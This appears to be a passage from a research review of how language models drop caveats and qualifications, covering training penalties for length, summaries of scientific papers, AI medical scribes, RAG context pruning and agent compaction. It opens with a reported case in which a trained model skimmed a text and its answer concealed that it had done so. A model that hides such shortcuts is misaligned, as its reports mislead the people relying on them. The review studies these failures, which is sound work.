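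Their penalty also led Qwen3-4B to skim in some cases, which its answer could conceal. They asked the model to count the spelling errors in a long text that contained one. Before training, it usually checked every word and was right 94% of the time. Afterwards, it was right 84% of the time, and in half of its failures it had skimmed paragraph by paragraph and reported no errors. A reader who sees only the count needs to be told that the model skimmed.

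### Were the lost claims caveats?

In the reasoning experiments, pressure to be brief sometimes removed caveats. In the medical test, a strict length target removed admissions that colleagues' opinions had decided a diagnosis. Such an admission is a caveat because it limits how far a doctor should trust the diagnosis. The inconsistent diabetes predictions are a different problem, because the reasoning still mentioned the same factor as before.

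The precision experiments can't settle whether caveats were lost at a higher rate than other claims. Most of the lost claims were probably ordinary detail, because answers contain more facts than warnings. But caveats may still have been more likely to disappear, because a specific warning is often less certain than the main finding, harder to confirm by search and less obviously relevant, and the rewards discourage claims with each of these features. However, a caveat stated plainly in a supplied document is as safe to repeat as any other sentence there.

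Researchers could test whether a precision reward removes caveats more than other content. Before training, experts would list the caveats that each answer needs, and researchers would pair each caveat with an ordinary fact of similar length that the untrained model states about as often and as confidently. After training, they would count how many of each remain. If 70% of the facts survive but only 50% of the caveats, the reward is selecting against caveats; if equal shares survive, it is cutting content in general. Training a copy of the model for the same number of steps without the precision reward would show how much of the loss the reward caused. The researchers should also record whether an answer that omits a caveat refers the reader elsewhere, since counting claims can't distinguish an open omission from a silent one.

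## Audits that compare summaries with their sources

When a model answers without a source text, researchers have to decide for themselves which caveats the answer needed. Summaries are easier to check because researchers can compare them with the caveats in the source. The most detailed audits of this kind cover research papers and notes of medical consultations.

### Broader claims in summaries of research

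In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries from ten models and checked whether they drew broader conclusions than their sources. The four older models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2 70B and Claude 2. The six newer ones, added in March 2025, were ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 3.3 70B, DeepSeek, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models produced 4,300 summaries of abstracts from 200 papers in leading medical and general science journals, and 600 summaries of full medical articles.

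Two coders labelled the conclusions of every source and summary as restricted or generalised. A third, who didn't know where the texts came from, labelled 100 of them. Peters and Chin-Yee report agreement of 0.79 to 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A conclusion counted as generalised if it had any of these features:

- It was a generic claim, which describes a whole category without words like "some" or "75%". One paper concluded that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide had beaten a placebo at controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.
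- It was in the present tense. In one trial, drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of a certain kind of early heartbeat than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them, which extends the result from the people in the trial to coffee drinkers in general.
- It recommended an action. One paper described its results as "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet" for people who already had heart disease. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered" as a preferred approach for them.

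These changes vary widely in importance. The dulaglutide summary omitted the doses, the 26-week duration and the lack of an effect on weight, and it added a claim about safety that the paper's conclusion didn't make. The Mediterranean diet summary went only slightly further than a paper that already favoured the diet.

The table covers the 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already had a generalised conclusion. It shows the share of summaries with a generalised conclusion after a plain request for a summary, and after a request that included "do not introduce any inaccuracies". A dash marks a combination that Peters and Chin-Yee didn't test.

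| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Peters and Chin-Yee describe LLaMA 3.3 70B's summaries as 39 times more likely than the abstracts to contain a generalised conclusion. That figure is an odds ratio, which compares the ratio of generalised to restricted texts in the summaries (89 to 11) with the same ratio in the abstracts (20 to 80). The share of texts with a generalised conclusion rose about four and a half times, from 20% to 89%.

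None of the three Claude models differed significantly from the abstracts. For Claude 2, this is because the counts nearly matched. The result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is less reassuring because the model broadened the conclusions of 22 abstracts and narrowed only two, a split that would rarely occur by chance. Its 40% is also almost the same as ChatGPT-4.5's 41%, which the paper counts as significantly different from the abstracts.

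The request for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion overall, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries improved. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest an analogy with people who think of a pink elephant because someone told them not to, but they didn't test this explanation. The request also didn't mention scope, so a statement like "coffee does not increase early heartbeats" may pass as accurate. That could explain why the request didn't help, but not why it made the summaries worse overall. Telling the models to work step by step made no significant difference.

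A lower temperature did help. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, and the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at zero than at 0.7. Most people can't lower it, because chatbot websites rarely offer the setting.

For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which experts summarise new research for doctors. The experts' summaries didn't differ significantly from the articles. Summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek had, on average, 4.85 times the experts' odds of containing a generalised conclusion. The ratio ranged from about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo in one of its tests to about 29 for DeepSeek, and the average excludes the Claude models, which did best on abstracts. The human writers were also unusually careful, and press officers, who have reasons to exaggerate, might have done worse.

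The study did not assess whether the broader claims were warranted, so its percentages measure departures from the source, and an unknown share of those departures were true. If several other trials agree about coffee, for example, "does not increase" may be well supported. But someone who asks for a summary of one paper will assume that the claim comes from that paper.

### How people and models read a generic claim

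The harm a generic claim does depends on how broadly readers interpret it. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 432 people a set of research conclusions, each worded as a generic ("statins reduce the risk"), in the past tense or with a hedge. They also ran the survey 50 times each on ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Both the people and the models rated how widely each conclusion applied on a five-point scale, from only the people studied to all people.

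Psychologists rated the generic claims 0.32 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points lower. ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 points higher than laypeople did, and DeepSeek 0.53 points higher. A scientist can therefore write a generic claim with a narrow meaning in mind, and a lay reader will interpret it more broadly even if the summary copies it word for word. An audit that compares wording will miss this difference.

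The researchers also asked which wording would best report a statistically significant, medium-sized effect. Among the people, 64% chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and only 6% chose "XYZ is an effective treatment". DeepSeek also mostly chose the first version, but ChatGPT-5 chose the second in 52% of its runs. One explanation it gave was that hedging can "dilute the message" for non-experts. Such an explanation is weak evidence of the real cause. But ChatGPT-5 had no word limit and no longer text to shorten, so its preference looks more like a learned style than a response to pressure for brevity.

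### Caveats that the abstract had already lost

Journals often put full papers behind a paywall, so a model may know a study only from its abstract. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested whether this matters. Thelwall gave GPT-OSS 120B, an open model, the full text of papers from eight journals and had it rate how strongly each paper stated its main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. The final samples ranged from 193 papers in the humanities journal to 2,955 in the healthcare journal.

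In six of the eight journals, the claims were weakest in the discussion. The exceptions were the humanities and social science journals, where claims were about equally confident in all three sections. A model that summarises only the abstract can therefore reflect it accurately and still sound more confident than the authors did in the discussion.

All eight journals belong to one publisher, MDPI, and a single model made all the ratings without a human check. Thelwall omitted the check because he wanted to know how a model would interpret each section. But the model rated all three sections of each paper in one reply, so its scores may partly reflect a general expectation that abstracts are bolder than discussions.

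Peters and Chin-Yee mostly compared summaries with abstracts. Of their 200 abstracts, 54% already had a generalised conclusion. If a caveat appeared only in a paper's discussion section, it was already missing from the abstract, so the audit couldn't count its omission from the summary.

Abstracts may also be losing hedges over time. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that the frequency of words such as "may" and "suggest" in machine-learning abstracts fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, after language models came into use. Authors' use of AI to write could explain this. However, Thelwall cites an earlier study of 2,652 articles in the journal *Science* that found hedging had also declined between 1997 and 2021, so some of the recent fall may continue an older trend.

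### Notes written by AI scribes

In medicine, the summary often becomes the official record. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts a note, which the clinician is supposed to check and sign. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. They used recordings of British doctors with actors as patients, consultations from a public American collection, and 40 scenarios they wrote themselves. The scribes produced 565 notes, because one wrote both a short and a detailed version.

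A language model searched every note twelve times, usually looking for one kind of error each time, and proposed 13,678 candidate errors. The researchers discarded the less important ones, leaving 5,898. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each candidate, and a third settled disagreements. This left 618 findings in 177 notes, or 31.3% of all notes. A physician on the team upheld 20 of the 21 findings in one sample, and a clinician from outside the team upheld all 12 in another.

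Some of these errors would be less likely in a hospital that connects the scribe to its patient records. In this test the scribes had no records and sometimes invented a patient's name or sex, or the date of a symptom. With those two classes of error excluded, 24.8% of notes still had a verified failure.

Several of the failures removed a caveat. In one consultation, the clinician asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note recorded a prescription without the answer. In another, the clinician told the patient to get in touch urgently if they suddenly gained weight, but the note listed sudden weight gain under routine follow-up. One note recorded a choice between two antibiotics as prescriptions for both. The last two are commission errors by the usual definitions, but the harm in each comes from omitting a qualification.

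Omissions made up 23.1% of the verified findings, a smaller share than either additions or incorrect statements. In earlier audits, omissions made up most of the errors. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025), medical residents reviewed 44 notes from two scribes, and omissions were 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. Fox and colleagues cite two other audits, in which omissions were 76.3% of errors across five products (Anderson and colleagues) and 86.3% in notes that ChatGPT-4 wrote from transcripts (Kernberg and colleagues). *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) tested seven scribes on eight acted consultations and found that omissions were 83.8% of errors.

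Other studies report far lower figures. Asgari and colleagues had 50 doctors check 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes and reported a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. In a pilot by Taylor and colleagues, physicians reviewed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and found accidental omissions in 18% of them.

| Audit | Omissions | As a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Kernberg and colleagues | 86.3% | all errors |
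| Draper and colleagues | 83.8% | all errors |
| Biro and colleagues, two products | 83% and 54% | all errors |
| Anderson and colleagues | 76.3% | all errors |
| Fox and colleagues | 23.1% | verified errors |
| Taylor and colleagues | 18% | notes |
| Fox and colleagues | 15.4% | notes |
| Asgari and colleagues | 3.45% | sentences in the transcripts |

### Why the counts differ so much

Much of the spread comes from the audits' different denominators. Asgari and colleagues' two rates can't be compared with each other, because the 1.47% hallucination rate is a share of the sentences in the notes and the 3.45% omission rate is a share of those in the transcripts. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, give the number of notes as 450, which works out at about 29 sentences and 0.42 hallucinations per note.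 If each transcript had 100 sentences, the average note would omit 3.45 of them. Omissions would then be 89% of all errors, a higher share than any in the table, even though the omission rate sounds negligible.

The reviewer's strictness matters at least as much. Fox and colleagues measured this by giving 1,295 of their candidate errors, from 115 notes, back to the harsher of their two reviewing models, this time telling it to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The model accepted 79.0% of the candidates, compared with 9.3% when told to refute whatever it defensibly could. The share of notes with at least one error rose from 27.8% under the original panel to 96.5%.

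Neither standard gives the true rate. The two clinicians who checked the findings also reviewed 13 important candidates that the panel had rejected, without knowing which ones they were, and judged all 13 to be real failures. This suggests that the strict count misses real errors, though clinicians may also tend to agree with whatever a reviewer shows them.

Strict review reduces the count of omissions more than the count of other errors. The panel accepted 24.6% of suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. A reviewer can check a suspected fabrication by searching the transcript, but confirming an omission also requires judging that the fact belonged in the note. Another model reread 40 rejected omissions and attributed 65% of the rejections to the fact being immaterial or unnecessary in such a note. In another 25%, it found the fact elsewhere in the note. A doctor who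 reads only the medication list would still miss a warning that the scribe put under family history. Fox and colleagues calculate that if the panel had accepted omissions as often as fabrications, omissions would have been the largest class of error.

The products differ too. In Biro and colleagues' study, the same reviewers applied the same definitions to both scribes, and the shares of omissions still differed by 29 percentage points.

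The two figures that count notes, 18% and 15.4%, are the most comparable, and they are close. Both are probably too low, because Fox and colleagues used a strict panel and Taylor and colleagues relied on physicians reviewing their own notes. Biro and colleagues point out that to notice an omission, a physician has to remember the consultation, which is hard after seeing several more patients.

Most omissions are minor, however. Four doctors rated the severity of every error that Draper and colleagues found, and considered only 5.3% of omissions serious, compared with 18.8% of hallucinations. But omissions were so much more common that they still accounted for 60% of the serious errors. The audits count missing facts of every kind, such as smoking habits and family history, so their omission rates don't measure how often caveats are lost.

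### Compared with clinicians

An error rate for AI notes is little help in deciding whether to use them without a rate for the clinicians they would replace. Fox and colleagues' census included no clinician-written notes. They did check such notes for their paper on automated judges, and those notes averaged 10.7 material discrepancies in one collection and 7.1 in the other. But that count used a different method from the census, so it can't be used to tell whether clinicians or AI systems omit more.

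In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025), seven primary care doctors wrote 70 invented patient records, each covering ten visits. GPT-4 and a doctor who hadn't written the record then each summarised it, following the same request for about 100 words to read before seeing the patient. Three other doctors rated both summaries without being told who had written them.

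The doctors' summaries scored slightly higher on average, 7.39 out of 10 against 7.00. GPT-4's summary scored higher for 25 of the 70 records, and the raters thought GPT-4 was less likely to omit important information. In one of those 25 cases, the doctor had made a significant omission. Accuracy was similar. GPT-4's main weakness was clutter. The raters agreed that a summary had nothing superfluous in 91.9% of ratings for the doctors but only 40.5% for GPT-4.

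This is evidence against the idea that AI summaries necessarily lose more than human ones, but it is limited. The raters could tell who had written a summary about 90% of the time, and they had all co-authored the study. Either GPT-4 or the human writers may have missed the 100-word target, so GPT-4 may have omitted less partly because its summaries were longer.

The result is compatible with the finding that AI summaries of medical articles were broader than the experts', because a summary can include every important fact and still state one too broadly. The human writers also differed, since *Journal Watch* authors summarise research for publication, while Shemtob and colleagues note that doctors don't normally write summaries of this kind.

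Overall ratings can also hide omissions. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, all six products left something out at least once, yet the reviewers rated every product's notes as good or excellent.

### Brevity, selection or learned style

These audits don't give a single rate of lost caveats. For medical abstracts, the rise in generalised conclusions after a plain request ranged from zero for Claude 2 to 69 percentage points for LLaMA 3.3 70B, and newer models may behave differently. For consultation notes, a cautious estimate is that one in six has an omission that matters. Those figures are high enough that a reader shouldn't assume a summary has kept the source's caveats.

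The cause is much less clear. A model might drop a caveat because it had too little room, because it misjudged what mattered, or because it had learned to write in a confident style. The summary looks the same in each case, and none of the audits gave a model the same source with different length limits.

Some of the changes can't be due to a lack of room. Replacing "did not" with "does not" saves no words, and turning a finding into a recommendation usually adds some. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that training on human ratings taught models to sound confident and widely applicable, which would also fit their finding that most newer models generalised more than the older ones. They had no access to the training, so this is a guess. The dulaglutide summary is harder to classify because it cut a 43-word conclusion to 18 words, so either brevity or style could explain the missing limits.

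Draper and colleagues found that their scribes' longer notes did not have significantly fewer errors, either in total (a correlation of 0.12) or counting only serious ones (−0.18). Each product wrote notes of roughly constant length, even though one consultation lasted about 5 minutes and another about 11. That looks like a built-in length target, which should make the products leave more out of longer consultations. With only 56 notes, the study could have missed a modest effect of length. The products also differed in many other ways, so including a good scribe that writes short notes could hide the harm that brevity does to a weaker one.

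The two versions from one of Fox and colleagues' scribes make a better comparison, because the product and the consultations were the same. The short and detailed notes averaged almost the same number of verified findings, 0.461 and 0.447. However, these figures combine omissions with inventions. A longer note has more room for both facts and mistakes, so the detailed notes could have had fewer omissions but more inventions. The same scribe produced all 53 findings in which a note left out the diagnosis the clinician had given the patient, and they occurred in both versions. Fox and colleagues attribute these omissions to the product's note format, and a higher word limit might not fix them.

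Other omissions occur because the model never receives the information. An audio-only scribe can't record the strength printed on a box of tablets unless someone reads it out. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe with both video and audio omitted 10 of 2,160 items of information from simulated medication histories and made 36 commission errors.

Kahl and colleagues found two of these causes in one tool. Ten physicians at a San Diego hospital system tested a program that used GPT-4 to summarise patients' charts, and left written comments on 147 summaries. They reported missing information 46 times and hallucinations or other errors only five times. Another 27 comments concerned technical limits. The tool could handle at most 8,192 tokens of input and output together. For one patient, that left room for two notes, so the tool could not use anything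 in the others. The physicians also found omissions that a larger limit would not have prevented, because the missing facts were in notes the tool had read. One summary, for example, left out the patient's assessment for a kidney transplant.

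## Pruning and compressing retrieved evidence

Unlike the San Diego tool, which ran out of room, many systems deliberately shorten their input by deleting text that seems unnecessary for answering the question.

AI systems usually prune evidence in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a language model answers from documents that a search has just found. A fast retriever picks candidate passages from a collection of perhaps millions. A slower reranker reads each candidate alongside the question and puts the most promising ones first. The top few passages go into the prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. With context pruning, another program deletes parts of those passages just before the model answers. This reduces the computation needed for each answer and can keep irrelevant material out of it.

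### How a pruner chooses sentences

*Provence* (Chirkova, Formal and colleagues, 2025) describes a pruner of the same name, trained on examples of sentences to keep and sentences to delete. To create these examples, the researchers took 370,000 search questions, retrieved five passages for each and numbered the sentences. Llama-3-8B then answered each question from a passage and cited the sentences it had used. The researchers labelled the cited sentences "keep" and all others "delete". They had instructed Llama to answer only the given question, without "any additional information".

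A much smaller model was trained to predict these labels. It takes the question and passage together as input and gives each token a probability of belonging in the shortened text. Provence keeps a sentence if more than half of its tokens have probabilities above a threshold set by the user, so it can keep a whole passage or almost none of it.

The table shows how well Llama-2-7B answered questions with full and pruned passages. An LLM judge compared each answer with a short reference answer. The figures in brackets show the share of text deleted.

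| Questions | Full text | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (web searches) | 71.8 | 72.4 (62%) | 72.6 (76%) |
| HotpotQA (several documents needed) | 57.0 | 56.7 (66%) | 56.0 (82%) |
| TyDi QA (Wikipedia) | 73.9 | 70.5 (63%) | 73.6 (76%) |
| PopQA (obscure facts) | 57.8 | 59.3 (69%) | 59.5 (76%) |
| SyllabusQA (course rules) | 52.9 | 49.8 (61%) | 51.0 (77%) |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 80.7 | 80.6 (49%) | 80.3 (67%) |
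| RGB (news) | 93.5 | 94.4 (61%) | 96.3 (69%) |

Deleting half to four fifths of the text lowered scores only slightly, and sometimes raised them. But these scores don't measure whether caveats survived, because the reference answers are only a few keywords long.

The same problem affects the choice of labels. The researchers also tried labelling any sentence relevant to the question as "keep". On Natural Questions, at the 0.1 threshold, a pruner trained this way deleted 39% of the text instead of 67%, and the answers scored 72.6 instead of 71.6. They preferred the narrower labels, presumably because the broader ones kept much more text for little gain. If some of the extra text was caveats, the scoring did not reward keeping them.

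### How a caveat can score as irrelevant

Suppose someone asks how much the invented tablet lowers blood pressure, and the search returns the four-sentence passage about it. A labelling model would probably answer "about 8 points on average" and cite one sentence. A pruner trained on many such examples might give these probabilities, which are also invented:

| Sentence | Likely label | Probability of keeping |
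|---|---|---|
| The tablet lowered blood pressure by about 8 points | Keep | 0.96 |
| It may reduce headaches | Delete | 0.03 |
| One of the three clinics found no effect | Delete | 0.22 |
| People with kidney disease need a blood test first | Delete | 0.05 |

With a threshold of 0.5, only the first sentence survives. A threshold of 0.1 also keeps the sentence about the clinic with no effect, but neither threshold keeps the one about the blood test. The answering model then reports a fall of 8 points, which is faithful to everything it received. In the examples that Chirkova and colleagues print, nothing marks where Provence removed text, so nothing in the answering model's input would prompt a warning that something is missing.

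One of those examples, which asks what the Tower of London was originally used for, shows a real loss of this kind. Provence kept a sentence about monarchs imprisoning people there, usually high-status individuals for short periods, but deleted the sentence describing imprisonment as "originally an incidental role". The paper presents this as a successful selection of the most relevant sentence and doesn't report what a model answered from it. But the pruned text would naturally lead to the answer "a prison", which the deleted sentence contradicts.

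Contrary evidence from a separate document is more likely to survive pruning than conditions and warnings, which often don't answer the question. Provence handles one passage at a time, so if another trial found no fall in blood pressure, the sentence reporting that would answer the question within its own passage.

Newer pruners use other signals with a similar weakness. *EnComp* (Do, Tran and colleagues, 2026) scores sentences by their marginal contribution, to preserve "answer-critical evidence". A warning that leaves the expected answer unchanged would contribute little. *REVA* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the words in a document that received most of the model's attention during earlier questions. If earlier users all asked how well the tablet works, the stored scores could lead it to delete the blood test even when the next user asks about kidney disease. *REVA* also reports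 that existing compressors didn't consistently beat keeping the first 512 tokens, which loses any caveat further down.

### How much evidence goes missing

Some studies measure whether the evidence for an answer survives compression, which is easier than measuring whether caveats do because the expected answer is known. In *Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a small model to extract evidence from retrieved passages. One extracted it immediately, and the other first wrote out its reasoning about the passages. Both copies had the same length limit and were tested only on questions whose passages contained the answer.

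The copy that reasoned first kept the answer in 75.2% of cases on Natural Questions and 67.7% on HotpotQA, compared with 70.8% and 60.6% for the copy that extracted immediately. Both had the same limit, so the difference came from better selection. Even the better copy lost the answer, which it was meant to keep, in about a quarter to a third of cases. Caveats may be lost more often, but the study didn't count them.

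The full system, EviOmni, adds concision pressure through a training reward that combines answer correctness, brevity of the extracted evidence and correct formatting. On Natural Questions, the smaller version cut the passages to about 1/38 of their length, while the share of exactly correct answers fell only from 42.0% to 41.1%. As with the length penalties discussed earlier, omitting a caveat usually earns a higher reward unless the reference answer includes that caveat.

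The amount of evidence lost also depends on the token budget. In one test, *CoRA-Bench* (2026) compares methods of selecting passages from 500 inputs, each longer than 128,000 tokens. With a budget of 32,000 tokens, a method that matches words kept 84% of the supporting facts and one that compares meanings kept 33%. With 128,000 tokens, they kept 92% and 73%. At the smaller budget, the choice of method made a bigger difference than the change in budget did.

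A model may be able to answer a question without the retrieved evidence, so its answer can stay the same when pruning removes that evidence. In *SELD*, Lei and Liu (2026) deleted a sentence that annotators had marked as evidence and, separately, an unmarked sentence of equal length. In 63–78% of their development pairs, the answer stayed the same both times. Developers who check only whether answers stay correct can therefore miss the loss of evidence that the next user of the shortened text may need. In 6 of 10 pairings of models, when deleting the marked sentence left one model's answer unchanged, it changed the other model's answer more often than deleting the unmarked sentence did.

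Lei and Liu also edited text that a real compressor, LLMLingua-2, had cut to half its length. They removed either words from the supporting evidence or an equal number of other words, then refilled both versions to the same length. Removing the supporting words lowered answer scores by 25 to 34 points more than removing other words, so the difference came from which words were missing.

Keeping evidence in the input doesn't ensure that a model uses it. *PruneRAG* (Jiao, Qi et al., 2026) defines an "evidence forgetting rate" as the share of questions answered wrongly among those for which the system retrieved every needed document. (The paper's formula divides by all questions, but its results fit only this narrower definition.) With Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, the rate was 65.2% for ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and searching, and 32.8% for PruneRAG. A single search followed by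 an answer had an even lower rate, 27.6%, perhaps because questions whose documents turn up in one search are easier.

PruneRAG splits a question into smaller ones and rejects answers that the model gives with low confidence, but it doesn't delete any retrieved text. The forgetting rate therefore measures how often evidence was available but didn't lead to a right answer, which bad reasoning could also cause. Still, a document that the system found early can get lost among later ones, which is a reason to prune.

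### When removing disagreement improves the score

Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Less is More for RAG*, make a stronger case for deleting evidence. Their method, Information Gain Pruning, has the answering model start an answer without any passage and again with each passage on its own. At every token, it measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the 128 likeliest continuations. Averaged over the answer, this gives an uncertainty between 0 and 1. A passage's score is then

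> gain = uncertainty without the passage − uncertainty with it

and the method deletes passages whose gain is below a threshold, such as 0.05.

Deleting passages raised the average answer score from 0.288 to 0.322 across five sets of questions, with up to five passages per question, and shrank the input by 76%. Reordering the passages by gain without deleting any left the score at 0.288, so the improvement came from the deletions.

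But the method treats well-founded doubt the same as confusion. Suppose the model's uncertainty about the tablet is 0.40 without any passage. A passage reporting a fall of 8 points lowers it to 0.15, a gain of 0.25. A passage on the clinic that found no effect raises it to 0.45, a gain of −0.05, so the method deletes that passage. Song and colleagues list "conditional constraints" and contradictory details, both of which are caveats, among the things that make answers less stable.

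The researchers also describe the method as reducing redundancy, but it scores each passage separately. It could keep five passages that all report the 8-point fall, because each has a high gain, and drop the only one that disagrees. The researchers acknowledge that the method doesn't model these interactions between passages.

Pruning also deletes passages that people considered relevant. On 2,724 questions, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.05 cut a standard relevance score from 0.084 to 0.046. The order of the passages didn't change, so the drop must come from deleting relevant ones. But the answer score rose from 0.254 to 0.268.

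The scoring helps explain why, because the benchmark calculates an F1 score from the words an answer shares with a short reference. If the reference is "8 points", the answer "8 points" scores 1. The answer "8 points, but none at one clinic" has seven words, including both reference words, so its precision is 2/7, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.44. The second answer is more informative but scores less than half as much. Some of the improvement could therefore come from shorter answers, although many of the deleted passages were probably off-topic or wrong.

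Questions with several valid answers have the same problem. One of the five sets, AmbigQA, consists of ambiguous questions, but the scoring uses whichever reference matches best, so a model can get full marks by answering one interpretation and ignoring the rest. With five passages from a word-matching search, AmbigQA improved the most of the five sets, from 0.282 to 0.345. One confident answer is usually enough for someone looking up a birthday, but a higher score on this kind of benchmark may mean a worse answer for someone who needs to know that two trials disagree.

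### Medical videos that seem more respectable when shortened

Hesitation and disagreement are useful clues when judging whether a source is reliable. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* tested this with 74 long Japanese YouTube videos. One of the researchers had labelled 64 of them as fake and 10 as real. The same model classified each video from its title, description and one of four versions of the transcript.

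| Transcript | Fake videos accepted as real (of 64) | Real videos recognised (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 4 |
| Summary | 32 | 8 |
| Passages found by search | 14 | 7 |
| Extracted medical sentences | 9 | 6 |

Conversational hedges like "maybe" and "I feel that" became rarer in both the summaries and the retrieved passages. Formal hedges like "possibility" and "not necessarily" became more common in the summaries, though total hedging fell. Institutional and technical terms made up a larger share of the text in both. The researchers suggest that these changes make a dubious video seem coherent and authoritative. Words expressing certainty also became rarer in the summaries, so the summaries didn't simply sound more certain.

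Hedging can't be the whole explanation, because the model still accepted nine fake videos even though the extracted sentences showed no significant change in hedging. Missing content may have mattered more there, since the extraction found only 23% of the medically relevant sentences in a sample of eight videos.

The form of the input changed the verdicts, since the videos and the classifier stayed the same. It's less clear that the model became worse at telling real videos from fake ones. With full transcripts, it labelled 69 of the 74 videos fake, including six of the ten real ones. When the real and fake groups are weighted equally, accuracy was 69% with full transcripts, 65% with summaries, 74% with retrieved passages and 73% with extracted sentences, though ten real videos are too few to rank these reliably. But for a system meant to catch dangerous advice, going from one missed fake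 video to 32 is a serious failure.

### Experiments that plant a qualifier

A more direct test would put a known caveat into a document, compress the document and check whether the caveat is still there. Such experiments are rare. Man and colleagues compared their benchmark with nine others and found only two that evaluate the compressed text itself. Neither adds conditions or minority views to the source documents.

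In 1,364 of the cases written for the study, one fact in a fictional chain holds only under a stated condition, and another paragraph explains that it doesn't hold otherwise. Another 1,838 cases are the kind mentioned earlier, where a needed view gets only one sentence. A judge model then checked the compressed text for each required statement, and its judgments matched people's on 93% of a sample.

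| Compressor | Condition kept | All views kept, science | All views kept, policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECOMP (rewrites text) | 5.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| EXIT (selects sentences) | 25.1% | 10.5% | 7.6% |
| BRIEF-Pro (rewrites text) | 61.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.1% | 60.3% | 22.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.5% | 45.5% | 65.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 85.2% | 69.9% | 65.8% |

The last three are general language models. Their prompts included worked examples and told them to keep qualifiers and distinct perspectives, so ordinary prompts might do worse. The example outputs were more than twice as long as the required statements, so the models generally had enough room for them. Provence wasn't among the compressors, but EXIT, like Provence, selects sentences.

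Gemma-4-31B failed to keep every required statement in 28.8% of the cases with a condition. The condition was missing in 14.8%, about half of the failures, although it was only one of three to five required statements. This suggests that conditions are more likely to be lost than ordinary facts, but doesn't prove it, because other statements may have been missing from the same outputs.

When Man and colleagues quadrupled the budget, the share of these cases in which every required statement survived rose by 55.7 percentage points for BRIEF-Pro but only 15.2 for EXIT. The tighter budget therefore caused many of BRIEF-Pro's losses, while most of EXIT's remained under the larger budget.

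## Summarising an agent's own history

Compaction shortens the record of an agent's own session, including the user's instructions, which may not exist anywhere else. By contrast, an agent can usually retrieve a document again after a pruner has shortened it.

### How compaction works

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the program running an agent has to send the model the session so far at every step. A long session outgrows the context window, the most text the model can accept at once. Models also tend to become less accurate as their input grows, so developers often compact a session well before the window is full. *Slipstream* (2026) describes compaction as a routine part of long tasks.

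Anthropic's developer guide *Compaction* describes how the company's service handles long conversations. When the input passes a threshold (150,000 tokens by default), the model writes a summary of the conversation. The service then drops every message before the summary, and the model continues from it.

According to the default prompt, the summary will replace the history and should let the model keep making progress on the task. It should contain anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc.", but the prompt doesn't mention constraints. OpenClaw's prompt does have a section for the user's constraints and preferences, so Summer Yue's agent was probably told to record instructions like hers.

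The full history usually stays in storage, but the agent no longer works from it. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Context Compaction Theory*. In their example, a session has reached 800,000 tokens, and writing a fresh 100,000-token summary for each new request would cost $13 and take more than 26 minutes. Agents such as Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI therefore keep the latest summary, and the next compaction summarises that summary and whatever has happened since. A rule missing from one summary can come back only if the user repeats it or the agent finds it stored somewhere else.

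The model also has to write the summary before it knows what the user will ask next. Even knowing the summary's purpose isn't always enough. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's service a list of 15,000 items and said that the summary would only be used to check whether an item was on the list. Answers based on the summary were close to random guesses. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for such checks, made far fewer errors in the same space, so a more accurate summary could in principle have fit.

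### Recreating the inbox deletions

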